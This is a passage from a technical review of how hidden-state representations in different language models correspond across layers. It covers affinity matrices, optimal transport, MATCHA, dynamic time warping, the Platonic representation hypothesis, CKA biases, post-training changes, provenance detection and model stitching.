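If both models have the same number of layers, only the exact diagonal counts. For Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, 26 per cent of the table counts, and for Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B, 61 per cent does. With models of very different depth, the test mainly shows that early layers don't match late ones. The test can't distinguish a straight band from a curved one, so the evidence for squeezed middle layers comes from how the tables look.

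### How the texts affect the correspondence

The diagonal depends on the input. When Wolfram and Schein gave one model passages from English books and the other model their German translations, the scores fell and only a weak diagonal remained. The two models' middle layers still resembled each other more than they resembled early or late layers.

With random strings of 100 characters as input, the diagonal disappeared, although many similarity scores stayed high. Early and late layers of different models all resembled one another, while middle layers did not. The early and late layers were grouping strings by their last few characters, so two strings ending in "Uc" would be neighbours. High similarity therefore doesn't show that two layers correspond unless they also match each other better than they match layers at other depths.

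Whether instruction tuning has a visible effect also depends on the input. The late layers of the base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B diverged on instruction prompts but not on web text. Wolfram and Schein suggest that late layers may perform the functions that tuning targets, or that Google may have tuned only those layers. Tuning only the late layers would explain why the early layers are unchanged, but not why the late layers match closely on web text.

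### Does extra depth only spread out the same computation?

A diagonal between a shallow and a deep model suggests that the deep one does the same things in smaller steps. Csordás and colleagues tested this by training a separate linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B. They scored each map by its relative error:

$$\frac{\lVert h^{14B}_l - f_{lm}(h^{1.5B}_m)\rVert}{\lVert h^{14B}_l\rVert}$$

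where $f_{lm}$ is the map from layer $m$ of the small model to layer $l$ of the large one. The two models share a tokenizer, so the researchers could compare them token by token. Training the maps took 80 GPU-days, which is why they tested only one pair.

The errors were lowest along the diagonal. The researchers conclude that the larger model is probably a "stretched out" version of the smaller one and does not perform entirely new computations.

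The best matches fall on a diagonal at equal relative depths, which counts against the idea that the larger model repeats the smaller one's steps in its first layers and then adds new stages. If it did, layers with the same number would match best at first, and the remaining layers would be hard to predict.

But the diagonal shows only where the error is lowest, so it can't reveal new computation that changes how low the error gets. Suppose a hidden state in the larger model has one part of length 3 that the smaller model also has and a perpendicular part of length 1 that is new. A map that predicts the first part perfectly and misses the second has a relative error of $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$. If every late layer contains a new part of this size, the diagonal looks just as clear as it would without them.

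A second 1.5B model trained from a different random seed would be a useful control. If the first small model's hidden states predicted the 14B model's as accurately as they predicted the other small model's, that would suggest the 14B model does little new computation. Even then, a linear map can extract information that the small model's hidden states contain but the model never uses.

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether models rely more on deeper layers for harder problems. Their depth score is the average layer number, weighted by how much skipping each layer affects the processing of later tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of reasoning steps in factual questions. However, models they trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps, so transformers can learn to do this.

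If depth only spreads out the same work, it is less obvious why deeper models are better. Among 132 base models on a public leaderboard, depth predicted performance even after Csordás and colleagues controlled for width. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, offer an explanation. They distinguish three ways in which a model could use extra layers:

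- Composition: later layers build new features from the results of earlier ones.
- Smooth refinement: all layers follow one gradual path, and more layers allow smaller steps.
- Averaging: many layers make similar corrections with different errors, which partly cancel.

In the Pythia models, the angle by which a middle layer turned the hidden state was roughly inversely proportional to the model's number of layers. The first and last layers made large turns in models of every depth. Successive middle layers moved the hidden state in nearly unrelated directions, which is inconsistent with it following a smooth path.

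The researchers then fitted a formula for prediction error to about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, which vary in width, depth and training data. The part of the error due to depth fell in inverse proportion to depth to the power of 1.2, with an uncertainty of 0.3. They favoured averaging based on this curve, the unrelated directions and experiments on small networks, although refinement can also produce such a curve. If they are right, more layers would improve a model even without adding a new kind of computation.

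This supports Csordás and colleagues' view of the middle layers, but not the idea that the whole network is stretched. If composition is right, early layers of shallow and deep models should also match by layer number. Liu and colleagues didn't test this directly, but Wolfram and Schein saw something close to it in the first 15 to 20 layers. Average angles could also miss new computations that occur on only a few tokens.

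### Matching one layer to several

Choosing only the best match for each layer hides other layers that match about equally well. Optimal transport instead gives each layer a weight and divides it among the other model's layers so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) applies this method to Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models, using 2,552 prompts and averaging over tokens. The resulting maps were diagonal, with early layers matched to early layers and late layers to late layers. One layer of a shallow model often matched several consecutive layers of a deeper one.

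Some of that spreading may come from the method. In the standard form of optimal transport, each layer of a model has equal weight, and all of that weight must be assigned to layers of the other model. A 16-layer model therefore can't be matched to a 28-layer one without splitting the weight of its layers. The method doesn't require a layer's weight to go to consecutive layers, so the fact that it does is more informative.

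Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, learn the correspondence from prompts. Their method, MATCHA, predicts all of a target model's hidden states from those of a source model in two steps:

$$\tilde X = \alpha(X)\,X, \qquad \hat Y = \tilde XW + \mathrm{FF}(\tilde XW)$$

Each row of $X$ is the last token's hidden state at one source layer. The matrix $\alpha$ has one row per target layer and one column per source layer, and each row sums to 1. Each row gives the weights for mixing the source layers into one target layer, so a reader can inspect $\alpha$ like an affinity matrix. The projection $W$ and the small network FF translate the mixture into the target model's coordinates. The method computes a new $\alpha$ for each prompt.

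The researchers trained MATCHA on about 1,000 conversations for each of the 42 ordered pairs of seven instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The table shows how often the true hidden state was the nearest to the prediction, out of 300 test prompts.

| Layer map | Same number of layers | Deeper to shallower | Shallower to deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by MATCHA | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
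| Same relative depth | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Based on CKA scores | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The learned maps mostly preserve the order of the layers, and much of their weight connects layers at similar relative depths. Each target layer draws on a band of source layers. When the models differ in depth, the band often curves in the middle of the network, which fits the uneven stretching that Wolfram and Schein observed. Restricting each target layer to its best one or few source layers made the predictions worse.

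The advantage over relative depth was about as large for models with the same number of layers as for models with different numbers, so it can't come mainly from correcting for different depths. Mixing neighbouring layers may help by averaging out noise. It is also the only way the method can treat layers differently, because all layers share the same $W$ and FF. One-to-one maps might do better with a separate translation for each pair of layers and enough training data.

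The poor result for CKA may have a simpler cause. The researchers turned the CKA scores into weights with a softmax, which makes the weights similar because the scores lie between 0 and 1. A layer with a score of 0.9 gets only 1.5 times the weight of one with 0.5. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well CKA identifies corresponding layers.

Sudakov and colleagues conclude that the correspondence may depend on the prompt, because two versions of MATCHA with a fixed layer map did worse. But they also tested a third version, whose fixed map was the average of the learned maps over a set of prompts. When they looked for the prediction nearest to each true hidden state, this version was the most accurate in 21 of the 42 pairs, and the full method in 19. The third version failed badly for some other pairs, so the evidence that layer maps depend on the prompt is mixed.

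### The trouble with Gemma

MATCHA worked less well with Gemma-2-2B, and the layer maps involving it were less clear. The six pairs with Gemma as the target scored 0.30 to 0.32 on a measure based on the target model's next-token predictions, while the averages for the three groups of pairs were 0.42 to 0.46. Sudakov and colleagues suggest that some models may have less clear layer correspondences than others.

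The learned layer map probably didn't cause the low scores, because matching by relative depth gave only 0.27 to 0.30 on the same pairs. Wolfram and Schein also found a significant diagonal for the base version of Gemma-2-2B with every other model, so its layers have counterparts.

One possible cause is the large values in Gemma's hidden states. MATCHA's squared errors on the original scale were about 7 to 8 for Gemma and at most about 1.1 for the other models. Before training, the method rescales each layer using a single mean and standard deviation for all coordinates, so if a few coordinates are far larger than the rest, they would still dominate the training error. Large coordinates can also affect mutual k-NN with cosine distance, but that method doesn't have to predict their values. Instruction tuning could also contribute, since MATCHA used the tuned version of Gemma. Repeating the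 test with the base version and without the largest coordinates would help separate these explanations.

### Is matching by layer number meaningless?

Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, seem to contradict the diagonal. They write that aligning layer $k$ of one model with layer $k$ of another is "not meaningful", because the middle layers look different even among their four transformers (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Pythia-1.4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-1B). They also studied the state-space model Mamba-1.4B.

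Much of the conflict disappears when depth is measured as a fraction of each model's total layers. Layer 12 is three quarters of the way through OLMo-1B, halfway through Pythia-1.4B and a quarter of the way through Mamba-1.4B, so Wolfram and Schein wouldn't expect these layers to match either.

The measure also contributes. Gabriel and colleagues based the remark on plots of each layer's two directions of greatest variance, and they represented each text by the average of its tokens' hidden states. In the middle layers of the transformers, these directions held 98 to 99.8 per cent of the variance. Massive activations at the first token may explain this, because they add more to the average of a short text than of a long one. The plots would then mostly show how long the texts are, and two models' plots could differ even if the models arranged the texts alike in all other directions.

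Later, the same paper compares layers at equal relative depth and does find agreement. It correlates the models' tables of cosine distances between 160 short texts, then repeats the test with a second set of texts. The average correlation was 0.64 to 0.65 at the final layer and 0.33 to 0.45 in the middle, while shuffled texts gave values around zero with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04. Text length did not explain the agreement.

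Linear maps between the middle layers also worked. Given one model's hidden state for a new text, they picked out the other model's hidden state for the same text from 32 candidates 56 to 67 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent by chance. When the maps were restricted to rotations, after reducing every model to 100 dimensions, they succeeded 26 to 40 per cent of the time. At the final layer, rotations succeeded 91 to 93 per cent of the time and linear maps 82 to 85 per cent. The middle layers therefore hold matching information, but arrange it in ways that differ by more than a rotation.

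Gabriel and colleagues found the weakest agreement between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the models, whereas Wolfram and Schein found no such dip. The two studies differ in their texts, in how they represent a text and in whether they compare all distances or only near neighbours. Gabriel and colleagues also compared only layers at the same relative depth. If a middle layer's best match in another model is at a different relative depth, it could be several layers away, and the middle layers would look less similar than they are. Computing full affinity matrices for their five models would show whether this explains the dip.

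The results for Mamba, a state-space model, support the idea that depth matters. At the final layer, the share of texts with the same nearest neighbour was 0.16 to 0.17 lower for pairs involving Mamba than for pairs of transformers. At three quarters of the depth, the gap was almost zero, so comparing only final layers would have made Mamba look more different than it is.

### Aligning profiles with dynamic time warping

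Magnitude profiles have only one number per layer, so they need a different method. Dynamic time warping, originally developed for speech recognition, aligns two sequences that go through similar stages at different speeds. *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) explains that the method builds a table of the mismatch between every position in one sequence and every position in the other, then finds the path through the table with the smallest total mismatch.

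The path starts at the first layer of both models and ends at the last layer of both. At each step, it advances by one layer in either model or in both, so it never goes backwards or skips a layer. If $p_i$ and $s_j$ are the profile values at layer $i$ of one model and layer $j$ of the other, the lowest total cost of reaching that pair is

$$D(i,j) = |p_i - s_j| + \min\{D(i-1,j),\ D(i,j-1),\ D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

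The value for the last pair of layers is the warping distance. *Dynamic Weight Alignment for Temporal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) defines it equivalently as the sum of the differences over all matched pairs.

Suppose model A has four layers with lengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and model B has six layers with lengths of 1, 2, 4, 4.2, 4.5 and 8. Each cell below holds the difference in length between a layer of A and a layer of B, and the path with the smallest total difference is in bold.

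| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 | B6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | **0** | 1 | 3 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 7 |
| A2 | 1 | **0** | 2 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 6 |
| A3 | 3 | 2 | **0** | **0.2** | **0.5** | 4 |
| A4 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3.8 | 3.5 | **0** |

The distance is 0.7. The first two layers of models A and B match one to one, and layer 3 of A matches three layers of B. Matching by relative depth would have paired layer 2 of A, which has length 2, with layer 3 of B, which has length 4.

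The analyst should first divide each profile by its own average, since the overall scale of the residual stream is arbitrary. Longer paths sum more differences, so comparing distances across many pairs of models also requires dividing each distance by the length of its path.

Time warping ignores some differences by design. *Deep Declarative Dynamic Time Warping for End-to-End Learning of Alignment Paths* (2023) describes the distance as invariant to shifts and uneven stretching. A model with lengths of 1, 2, 4, 8, 8 and 8 would be at distance zero from model A, even though its stream stops growing two layers before the end. The path shows this difference, so an analyst should report the path along with the distance.

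A small distance is also weak evidence that layers correspond. The norm of most residual streams grows with depth, and the algorithm can closely align many rising curves. It also assumes that the stages come in the same order in both models, so it can't detect a different order. Wolfram and Schein's search for the best match had no such restriction, so the order they found is more convincing.

An analyst can combine the two approaches by running time warping on an affinity matrix, using 1 minus the similarity score as the distance between two layers. The path then follows the band of high scores, whether straight or curved, and matches layers by how they arrange the texts rather than by vector length.

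## How far models agree, and what family, release date and scale explain

An affinity matrix shows which layers of two models match best, but even the best match can be poor. Researchers have also asked how closely matching layers agree and whether the agreement grows as models improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that it does, and that neural networks trained on different data and for different objectives are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, images and texts are the shadows, and the networks gradually recover the world behind them.

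### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues used mutual k-NN to measure agreement among 78 image models on photographs of places. They grouped the models by performance on a range of other vision tasks. The best-performing models resembled one another more than the weak ones did.

They also compared language models with image models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The language model processed the captions, the image model processed the pictures, and the score measured how often neighbouring captions belonged to neighbouring pictures. Better language models agreed more with the image models. Language models that agreed more with the image model DINOv2 also did better on HellaSwag and GSM8K.

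The highest score between a language model and an image model was only 0.16. A later study repeated the comparison with 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours. At those settings, a score of 0.16 means the models share an average of 1.6 of ten neighbours, about 16 times as many as expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the score reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement. Captions leave out much of what a picture shows, and more detailed captions raised the score in a separate test.

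The researchers suggest three reasons for convergence. A model that has to solve many tasks has fewer suitable representations to choose from, a larger model is more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every picture or sentence corresponds to exactly one event. Some models learn by judging which observations occur together. In this world, the dot products of their vectors would satisfy

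$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a\mid b)}{P(a)} + c$$

If observing $b$ makes $a$ four times as likely, the dot product is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ plus a constant. Pictures and sentences about the same events have the same probabilities, so their dot products would also be the same.

The researchers acknowledge that real captions don't identify a single picture, so the argument doesn't apply directly to real models. But it does make the hypothesis more specific. If all dot products converge, so do all distances, and measures that use every pair of inputs, such as CKA, should rise along with mutual k-NN.

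### Corrections for width and layer choice

CKA rises with the language model's performance, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* attributes most of this trend to two biases. One is that the CKA expected by chance rises with the language model's width. Suppose an image model has a width of 1,024 and the comparison uses 1,024 inputs. Murphy and colleagues' formula for random vectors gives a chance CKA of 0.50 for a language model of width 1,024 and 0.67 for one of width 8,192. Better language models tend to be wider, so their scores would rise even if they had nothing more in common with the image model.

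Width also inflates the CKA scores of models whose hidden states share a signal. If that signal accounts for half the variance in each model's hidden states, the true CKA can be 0.25, but the measured CKA approaches 1 as width grows and the number of inputs stays fixed.

The other bias comes from reporting only the best-matching pair of layers, as Huh and colleagues did. If each of the 1,344 layer pairs of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B had a 5 per cent chance of passing a threshold by luck, about 67 would pass. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller, but deeper models still have more chances of getting a high score by luck.

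Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum does not remove this bias, so the researchers apply their shuffling procedure to the maximum itself. Each time, they apply the same shuffle to every layer of one model and take the highest score in the whole affinity matrix.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs, each with a language model and an image model. The table shows how strongly each similarity score correlates with the language model's performance rank. The Procrustes result comes from only 48 pairs.

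| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual k-NN, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After the correction, the trend in mutual k-NN is almost unchanged, while the trends in the other measures shrink or vanish. The researchers therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the whole arrangement. The correction removed most of the evidence that overall agreement increases, but all 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure.

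A correlation of 0.45 across only about a dozen language models does not rule out a weak trend in overall agreement. The result for debiased CKA is more convincing because that measure already corrects the width bias in each score. The remaining trend of 0.65 could therefore come largely from choosing the best layers.

The researchers also conclude that models agree on which inputs are close but not on how close they are, because CKA with a very narrow RBF kernel showed no agreement above chance for most pairs. This evidence is weak because such a narrow kernel registers almost no similarity between different inputs. With $\sigma = 0.1$, two inputs at a distance of 1 have a similarity of $e^{-50}$, which is practically zero. If most distances are about that large, the table of similarities has ones on the diagonal and almost zero elsewhere, so it can't be used to tell whether the models agree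 about distances.

In this test, the researchers compared language models from the older BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families only with image and video models, so the results don't show how closely two language models agree or whether newer ones agree more.

### Near neighbours and distant texts

Wu and Khosla compared language models with one another and found much stronger agreement about the overall arrangement of texts than about the distances between close neighbours. RSA and mutual k-NN scores are on different scales, so comparing the two can't show this. Their method, neighbourhood-weighted RSA, uses one kind of correlation throughout and changes only which pairs of texts count:

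1. Compute the distance between every two texts in each model.
2. Rank all pairs from nearest to farthest, separately for each model, and keep these ranks from then on.
3. Give a pair a weight of 1 if either text is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours in at least one of the models, and 0 otherwise.
4. Correlate the two models' ranks over the pairs with a weight of 1.
5. Increase $k$ and repeat until every pair counts.

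If $u_{ij}$ and $v_{ij}$ are the ranks of a pair in the two models and $W_{ij}$ is its weight, the score is

$$r_W=\frac{\sum W_{ij}(u_{ij}-\bar u)(v_{ij}-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum W_{ij}(u_{ij}-\bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum W_{ij}(v_{ij}-\bar v)^2}}$$

where $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ are weighted means. With all pairs included, this is ordinary RSA. A second version lets the weights fall gradually with distance.

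The researchers applied the method to 16 models and 10,000 sentences from each of two web collections. They averaged the hidden states of all tokens in the second-to-last layer. The correlation was about 0.10 with 50 neighbours per sentence, about 0.31 with 2,000 neighbours and about 0.53 with all pairs. The gradual weights gave the same pattern.

These averages cover a mixed set of 16 models. Eight are encoders such as BERT, which read a whole sentence at once and fill in or check words instead of predicting the next token. Of the 120 pairs, 64 combine an encoder with a left-to-right model, and only 15 consist of two recent Llama, Qwen or Mistral models. Agreement among current models could be much higher than the average.

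### Why shared neighbours are compatible with a low correlation

Wolfram and Schein used mutual k-NN, which counts shared neighbours, and found layers of different models that shared up to seven of a text's ten nearest neighbours. This is compatible with a correlation of 0.10 from neighbourhood-weighted RSA, which correlates distances among pairs that at least one model places close together. That correlation can be low or even negative when most neighbours are shared.

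Suppose two models each have three near neighbours for a text and share two of them, so four pairs count. For simplicity, a near pair has a rank of 1 and any other pair has a rank of 5.

| Neighbour | Rank in model A | Rank in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1 | 1 |
| Shared | 1 | 1 |
| Only in A | 1 | 5 |
| Only in B | 5 | 1 |

The models share two thirds of their neighbours, but the correlation is −0.33. The method leaves out all the pairs that are far apart in both models, which would have raised the correlation, and keeps those on which the models disagree.

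Wu and Khosla point out that their method doesn't always give lower scores for close neighbours, since these agreed perfectly in their example of 20 points in five classes. But real models never match perfectly, and selecting pairs this way lowers the score of any two models that agree only approximately. A useful baseline would compare two slightly noisy copies of the same model. If their score fell just as steeply for close neighbours, the drop from 0.53 to 0.10 would be weak evidence of differences between models.

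Another of their experiments supports this caution. They built groups of 50 sentences that share a feature and measured ordinary RSA within each group. Agreement was 0.50 among sentences with the same meaning, 0.52 among prompts for the same task and 0.48 across a varied set of sentences. It was much lower, at 0.33, only among sentences with the same grammatical structure. Restricting the texts to a narrow subject therefore doesn't reduce agreement by itself. Agreement drops sharply when the models' own distances determine which pairs count, although paraphrases can also be farther apart in a model than nearest neighbours are.

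Models can agree closely on the nearest neighbours of single words. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compared eight instruction-tuned models on 5,000 common English nouns. Each model's similarities between words had an average correlation of 0.74 with a consensus, calculated by averaging the similarities over all layers of the other seven models. The model and the consensus shared 51 per cent of a word's five nearest neighbours and 56 per cent of its nearest 200, compared with 0.1 and 4 per cent by chance.

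Averaging seven models removes some of their individual quirks, so two single models would probably agree less. Agreement also depended heavily on context. The correlation was about 0.8 when every word appeared in the same prompt, but 0.57 when the researchers averaged each word's hidden states over 50 natural sentences.

### Which changes of meaning reduce agreement

A high RSA score doesn't prove that two models represent meaning similarly, since it could reflect shared vocabulary or sentence length. Wu and Khosla tested this by altering sentences for one of the two models. They correlated model A's distances between original sentences with model B's distances between one original sentence and the altered version of another. If the alteration hardly moves a sentence in model B, the correlation stays about the same.

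The table shows the results for which they give exact scores.

| Change to one model's sentences | Agreement on the originals | Agreement after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Negation, such as "nobody" for "a person" | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Paraphrase | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Random word order | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Only the content words, in random order | 0.47 | 0.21 |

Three other changes had almost no effect: swapping who did what to whom ("The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president"), changing the structure of embedded clauses, and reversing the order of two sentences.

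The models may still represent who advised whom, even though swapping president and doctor has a small effect. The test uses 750 pairs of sentences about many subjects. The swap could move each sentence's representation a little without changing which subjects are close together, and the overall correlation would barely change. The sentences for negation also come from a different dataset than the others. If they resemble one another more, a shift of the same size would disturb more of the distances between them.

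The effects of negation and word order grow through the middle layers. In the first layer, scrambled sentences agree with the originals nearly as well as the intact sentences do, which suggests that early layers mainly reflect which words are present. The growing effect of negation is also evidence that it involves more than replacing one word.

Much of the agreement doesn't require meaning. The correlation was still 0.31 when both models received the same lists of invented words, and about 0.48 for sentences with a single invented word. More than half of the usual score could therefore come from properties such as length and spelling. Researchers who want to show shared meaning should include nonsense texts as a baseline.

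### Linguistic signatures of 43 models

RSA can show that two layers arrange sentences alike, but not which properties of the sentences are responsible. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for identifying those properties. The 2026 version of the study covers 43 models from ten families, ranging from 100 million to 14 billion parameters. They include transformers, state-space models and RWKV-7, a family of recurrent networks.

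The study used about 7,700 artificial sentences such as "The woman who sees the girl likes the queen." Twelve features describe each sentence. They include whether the relative clause follows the subject or the object of the main clause, whether the people are singular or plural, how common the nouns are and whether the main verb is "see" or "like".

For every pair of sentences, the method lists the features in which they differ. It then learns a matrix of weights $W$ that predicts the distance between their hidden states from this list of differences $D_{ij}$:

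$$\widehat D_{ij}=\sqrt{D_{ij}^{\top}\,W\,D_{ij}}$$

Suppose $W$ has a weight of 4 for the type of relative clause, 1 for the verb and 0 for combinations of the two. Sentences that differ only in the verb have a predicted distance of 1, and those that differ in both have a predicted distance of $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$. Training adjusts $W$ until the predicted distances rank the sentence pairs as similarly as possible to the real distances.

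The researchers then shuffle the values of one feature at a time across new sentences and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. If shuffling the type of relative clause lowers the correlation with the real distances from 0.60 to 0.25, that feature has an importance of 0.35. The list of importances is the layer's linguistic signature. To compare whole models, the researchers align the models' sequences of layer signatures with dynamic time warping.

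In one example, layer 14 of Pythia-6.9B had a signature similar to that of layer 21 of Mamba-790M, because both layers mainly separated sentences by the type of relative clause. Layer 16 of Qwen3-4B had a different signature, although Qwen3-4B is a transformer like Pythia-6.9B and is closer to it in size. An RSA score could show that these layers differ, but not that relative clauses are the reason.

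A signature covers only the features the researchers chose. The predicted distances correlated with the real ones at 0.5 to 0.7 in the middle layers but only about 0.2 in the earliest and latest layers, so the signatures there describe a small part of how those layers arrange the sentences.

### What release date stands for

Jalouzot and colleagues also applied the same method to models instead of sentences. The features were each model's family, architecture class, number of parameters, release date, depth, depth-to-width ratio and number of training tokens. Release date best predicted how similar two models' signatures were, followed by family. Number of parameters, training tokens and depth contributed less, and architecture class and depth-to-width ratio contributed little.

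This counts against a simple version of the Platonic hypothesis in which size alone makes models alike. It is weaker evidence that a model's generation determines how it represents language, because the researchers chose release date as a stand-in for many changes that tend to happen together, such as new activation functions, normalisation, attention designs and training data. Two of the newer families, Llama-3.2 and Ministral-3, were also trained partly by distillation from larger models. Comparing the three LLaMA generations raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

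The amount of training data is especially hard to separate from the release date. The five oldest families (GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, Mamba and Mamba-2) trained on at most about 300 billion tokens, while the five newer ones all trained on at least a trillion, and Qwen3 on 36 trillion. When two predictors contain much of the same information, shuffling one has a limited effect on the predictions because the other can partly replace it. So the low importance of training data here is not strong evidence that it matters little.

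The 43 models also amount to fewer than 43 independent observations. Models in one family usually appear within a short time of each other, so the effect of release date rests on about ten families. Families resemble each other for many reasons, and a different selection of ten could change the ranking of the predictors.

The researchers left out Pythia-2.8B because its signature was degenerate and didn't fit those of neighbouring Pythia models, and they suspected a corrupted file or failed training. They may be right, but removing a model because it differs from its family could make families look more uniform than they are. Reporting the results with and without it would show how much the exclusion matters.

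The finding that architecture matters little is more convincing, because models with very different designs had similar signatures. The study gives two examples of closely matching layers, and both pair a Pythia transformer with a Mamba state-space model. Those families appeared within about a year of each other and were trained on 207 and 300 billion tokens, so similar training could have made them alike.

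All these conclusions come from sentences with only one kind of construction and two verbs, so the study measures how models arrange sentences with relative clauses. Tests of other grammar, factual knowledge or reasoning could produce a different grouping. To test the effect of generation directly, researchers would have to train old and new designs on the same data, and the same design on old and new data.

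### Changes after further training

Comparisons between a base model and its further-trained descendants are easier to interpret because the models share an architecture and starting weights. The type of training greatly affects how similar a descendant stays to its base. *RL's Razor* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers that the model generates itself. The two methods reached similar accuracy on a new task, but on a version of CKA restricted to near neighbours, the model trained with reinforcement learning had a similarity of 0.94 to its base, compared with 0.56 for the model trained with supervised fine-tuning.

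*PRISM* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning changed the hidden states little, with CKA between models before and after it close to 1 at every layer. Mid-training, an earlier stage of further training, changed them more. In a 40-layer model, CKA with the base model at the final layer was about 0.63 on maths problems but 0.89 on Wikipedia text, so a comparison using only Wikipedia would have missed most of the change.

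The scores in *PRISM* come from no more than 200 texts, too few to rule out an upward bias in CKA. But the score of 0.63 shows that CKA could detect a difference in at least one case. Tsatsos's direct comparison, which doesn't have this bias, also found almost no change after reinforcement learning.

Most of the change from post-training appears in late layers. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the CKA between the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo2-32B stayed above 0.98 through layer 56. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning for tool use, similarity declined smoothly with depth, both in the residual stream and in the separate outputs of attention and the MLPs.

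This pattern doesn't show that training changed the late layers' weights most. A change in layer 5 alters the input to every later layer, so differences can accumulate even if training changes all layers equally. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving corresponding layers of both models the same input, taken from the base model, and comparing their outputs.

Individual features can also change when CKA is near-perfect. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes hidden states using a fixed sparse autoencoder with 32 active features at a time. The largest change in any feature was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. By the end of training, the overlap between the sets of active features had fallen from 1 to 0.716. If this compares the 32 features active for the same token, about 27 of them were still active. However, the autoencoder explained less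 than half the variance in the hidden states, so these features describe them only partly.

### Identifying a model's parent

Developers sometimes want to know whether someone built a model from theirs without permission. Hidden states might reveal this if derived models stay close to their parent. *REEF* (2024) tests this idea with CKA. Models derived from a given parent had an average similarity of 0.96 to it, while unrelated models averaged 0.24.

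*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) objects that *REEF* uses only 200 texts, few enough for ordinary CKA to overestimate similarity greatly. The bias can't have been extreme for the unrelated models in *REEF*, because their reported average was 0.24, while random vectors of width 4,096 would score about 0.95 with 200 texts. But the size of the bias differs between models, so a threshold that works for one family may fail for another.

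Even without the bias, similarity would not reliably indicate shared ancestry. Unrelated models can have similar hidden states, as the comparison of 5,000 nouns shows, and a descendant's hidden states can move far from its base model's after enough further training. Methods that compare outputs have a similar problem. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes two Pythia-1.4B models trained independently on similar data. Their outputs had a similarity of 0.80, while the similarity between one of them and its own fine-tuned descendant was only 0.77. A standard test would have classified the independent models as related with great confidence.

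Because CKA ignores rotation, it also misses a useful sign of ancestry, the shared coordinates that give a base model and its descendants a high direct cosine. For the same reason, a developer can't lower the CKA score by rotating a copied model's weights, though rotating them would defeat the direct comparison.

If the weights are available, comparing them may identify a parent more reliably. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) describes Trace, a method that compares the spectra of models' weight matrices. Pairs of models that share a base scored at least 0.997, and pairs that merely belong to the same series scored at most 0.930, so Trace separated the two groups perfectly. Distinguishing models in the same series from models of independent origin was harder, with an AUC of 0.85.

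## Whether similar hidden states do the same work

A high similarity score shows that two layers arrange the same texts in similar ways, but not that they carry the same information or that later layers use it in the same way.

Suppose eight texts cover every combination of topic ($t$, sport or politics), tone ($s$, positive or negative) and style ($f$, formal or informal), with each property coded as 1 or −1. Two models each answer yes or no for every text, using hidden states of width two.

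| Case | Model A's hidden state | Model B's hidden state | What decides the answer | CKA | Texts with the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same states, different use | $(t, s)$ | $(t, s)$ | topic in A, tone in B | 1 | half |
| Similar arrangement, different information | $(10t, s)$ | $(10t, f)$ | tone in A, style in B | 0.9999 | half |
| Different states, same answers | $(s, 3t)$ | $(s, 3f)$ | tone in both | 0.01 | all |

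If two models have identical hidden states but their later layers read different coordinates, every similarity measure still gives a perfect score. If both models have a large topic coordinate, it dominates CKA, so the score stays high even though only model A stores the tone. Large coordinates that the later layers ignore can also bring CKA close to zero, even when the models give identical answers for the same reason.

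### Stitching two models together

Model stitching tests whether one model's layers can work with another model's hidden states:

1. Run a text through model A up to layer $i$.
2. Convert each token's hidden state with a learned map $\varphi$.
3. Run the converted vectors through the layers of model B that come after layer $j$.
4. Measure the prediction error and compare it with model B's own.

The combined network, $B_{>j}\circ\varphi\circ A_{\le i}$, runs model A through layer $i$, applies the map $\varphi$ to the result, and passes the output to the layers of model B after layer $j$. Researchers train only $\varphi$ and leave both models unchanged. The increase in error is called the stitching penalty.

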